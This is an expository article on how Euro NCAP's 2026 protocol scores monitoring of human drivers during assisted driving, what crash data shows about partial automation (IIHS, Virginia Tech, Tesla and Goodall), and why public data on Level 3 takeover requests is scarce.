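Since January 2026 Euro NCAP has also scored monitoring during Level 2 driving, under its *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026). Hands-on detection is worth up to 5 points, but a car that only measures steering force gets none. Detecting distraction is worth up to 20 points, with 6 for long looks away, 6 for repeated glances and 8 for phone use. A car earns a 4-point bonus if it locks the driver out of the assistance system for the rest of the journey after three distractions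 in 30 minutes.

The bonus can't raise the distraction score above 20, so a car can get full marks without any lockout. The bonus can also make up for lost points. Four of the 8 phone points are for harder cases, such as a phone held high on the steering wheel. A car that misses all four points but has the lockout could still score 20.

Several kinds of risky behaviour can still pass:

- A driver who looks away for 2.5 seconds in every ten stays under both limits, despite spending a quarter of the trip not looking at the road.
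- The phone tests leave out the central part of the driver's view through the windscreen. A phone held there, in line with the road, is what defeated Ford's camera in NTSB's test.
- With the automation on, a car may wait longer before warning about a long look away, for example 4.5 seconds instead of three, provided that it uses the normal limit in at least one situation where attention is critical.
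- The Level 2 score includes points for responding to sleep and unresponsiveness but none for detecting drunkenness, a factor in the Philadelphia crash.

Manufacturers give Euro NCAP much of the evidence in a dossier, and a laboratory then checks a sample of their claims. This lets Euro NCAP cover drivers of many heights, ages and skin tones without the expense of running every test itself. However, a spot check can miss a weakness that the dossier leaves out.

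Euro NCAP's overall grades are hard to use as a measure of how well a car monitors its driver. In *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* (2025), Euro NCAP graded nine cars under its older rules, which checked mainly whether drivers kept their hands on the wheel. The Tesla Model S scored 30% for Assistance Competence, partly because of the name Autopilot and its resistance to the driver's steering, but 94% for Safety Backup, which covers emergencies. It still received a "Moderate" grade overall. The Volvo EX30 got the same grade, although it did not lock drivers out after repeated hands-off alerts.

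The new rules also link monitoring to a car's star rating. A car with a Level 2 system can earn the rating's driver-monitoring points only if the Level 2 assessment gives it at least half marks both for monitoring and for cooperating with the driver's steering. In September, Euro NCAP (2026) published ratings for four cars, with "Safe Driving" scores from 58% to 79%. That category also includes seat-belt reminders and physical buttons, so a buyer cannot tell from the score how a car responds to a driver on the phone.

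### Does partial automation reduce crashes?

The need for better monitoring depends partly on whether the automation prevents more crashes than inattention causes. In July 2024 IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, published comparisons of crash records and insurance claims for Nissan and BMW models with different sets of features. They found clear benefits from crash-avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking, but no convincing evidence that partial automation reduced crashes further.

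This does not show that the systems have no effect. The comparison is between cars with the feature and cars without it, because insurers and police rarely know whether it was on. If drivers used it on trips that account for a fifth of their crashes, and it prevented 20% of those, total crashes would fall by only 4%. A drop that small is easy to miss among differences in owners, mileage and other equipment.

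Recordings of drivers can show whether the system was on, but they contain few crashes. Virginia Tech studied drivers in borrowed cars and recorded 54 safety-critical events, 24 with the systems on and 30 with them available but off. After adjusting for exposure, the researchers found a significantly higher rate of these events with the systems on. They suggested that drivers new to the systems may have been exploring what the cars could do, so the result may not apply to people who have used them for years.

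By contrast, Tesla reported one crash for every 7.08 million miles with Autopilot on in the third quarter of 2024, and one for every 1.29 million without it. The main objection to this comparison is that people use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads.

An invented example shows how much the mix of roads can matter. In it, the software has no effect on safety, and cars crash once every 4 million miles on motorways and once every million miles elsewhere. If motorways account for 90% of the miles driven with the software on but only 20% of those driven with it off, the published figures would be one crash per 3.1 million miles with the software and one per 1.2 million without it. The ineffective software would look more than twice as safe as a human driver.

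Earlier Tesla figures appeared to show 43% fewer crashes with Autopilot. In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, Goodall (2023) found that this reduction shrank to 10% after he adjusted for road type, and became an 11% increase after he also adjusted for drivers' ages. He had to take both adjustments from other data, so it is uncertain whether Autopilot reduces or increases crashes. Tesla also compares itself with a national average that includes older cars and many crashes too mild to set off an airbag, while it mainly counts its own crashes only if an airbag or another restraint fired. It has since separated motorways from other roads in figures for its newer system, which answers the objection about road type.

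### Level 3 cars and real takeover requests

All these studies are about drivers who were supposed to be watching the road. Very few people have owned a car that let them stop watching it. Honda leased 100 Level 3 Legends in Japan in 2021. Mercedes-Benz began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022, and then offered it in California and Nevada. In Germany the system worked at up to 60 km/h at first and later at up to 95 km/h. BMW followed in Germany in 2024 with a system for traffic jams that worked at up to 60 km/h.

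After weak demand, Mercedes left its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, out of the revised S-Class it introduced in January 2026 and turned to more capable Level 2 systems. In December 2025, China had approved its first two Level 3 models for limited operation on designated roads in Beijing and Chongqing, but not for general sale.

Almost no field data on how drivers respond to real takeover requests is public. Every car approved under UN Regulation 157 logs its requests and what followed. From those logs, outsiders would need the total number of requests, how many drivers responded within ten seconds, and what happened in the next minute. Crash reports cover only the worst outcomes, so without the total, nobody can tell how often handovers go badly.

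The lack of public crashes is also weak reassurance. If 300 real handovers all ended safely, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. Showing with similar confidence that the rate was below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 handovers without a failure. European Level 3 cars have mostly driven in slow, dense traffic, so even a good record there would be little evidence that handovers are safe at 130 km/h.

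Level 2 recordings cannot fill the gap, because the drivers in them were meant to be supervising. When a Level 2 system switches itself off, drivers tend to look back and forth between the road and the instrument panel, which suggests that they are trying to work out what has happened. Simulator experiments include handovers to drivers who were not supervising, but not the months of ordinary driving between requests. Only records from real cars can show how quickly a driver watching a film responds to a request after months without one.
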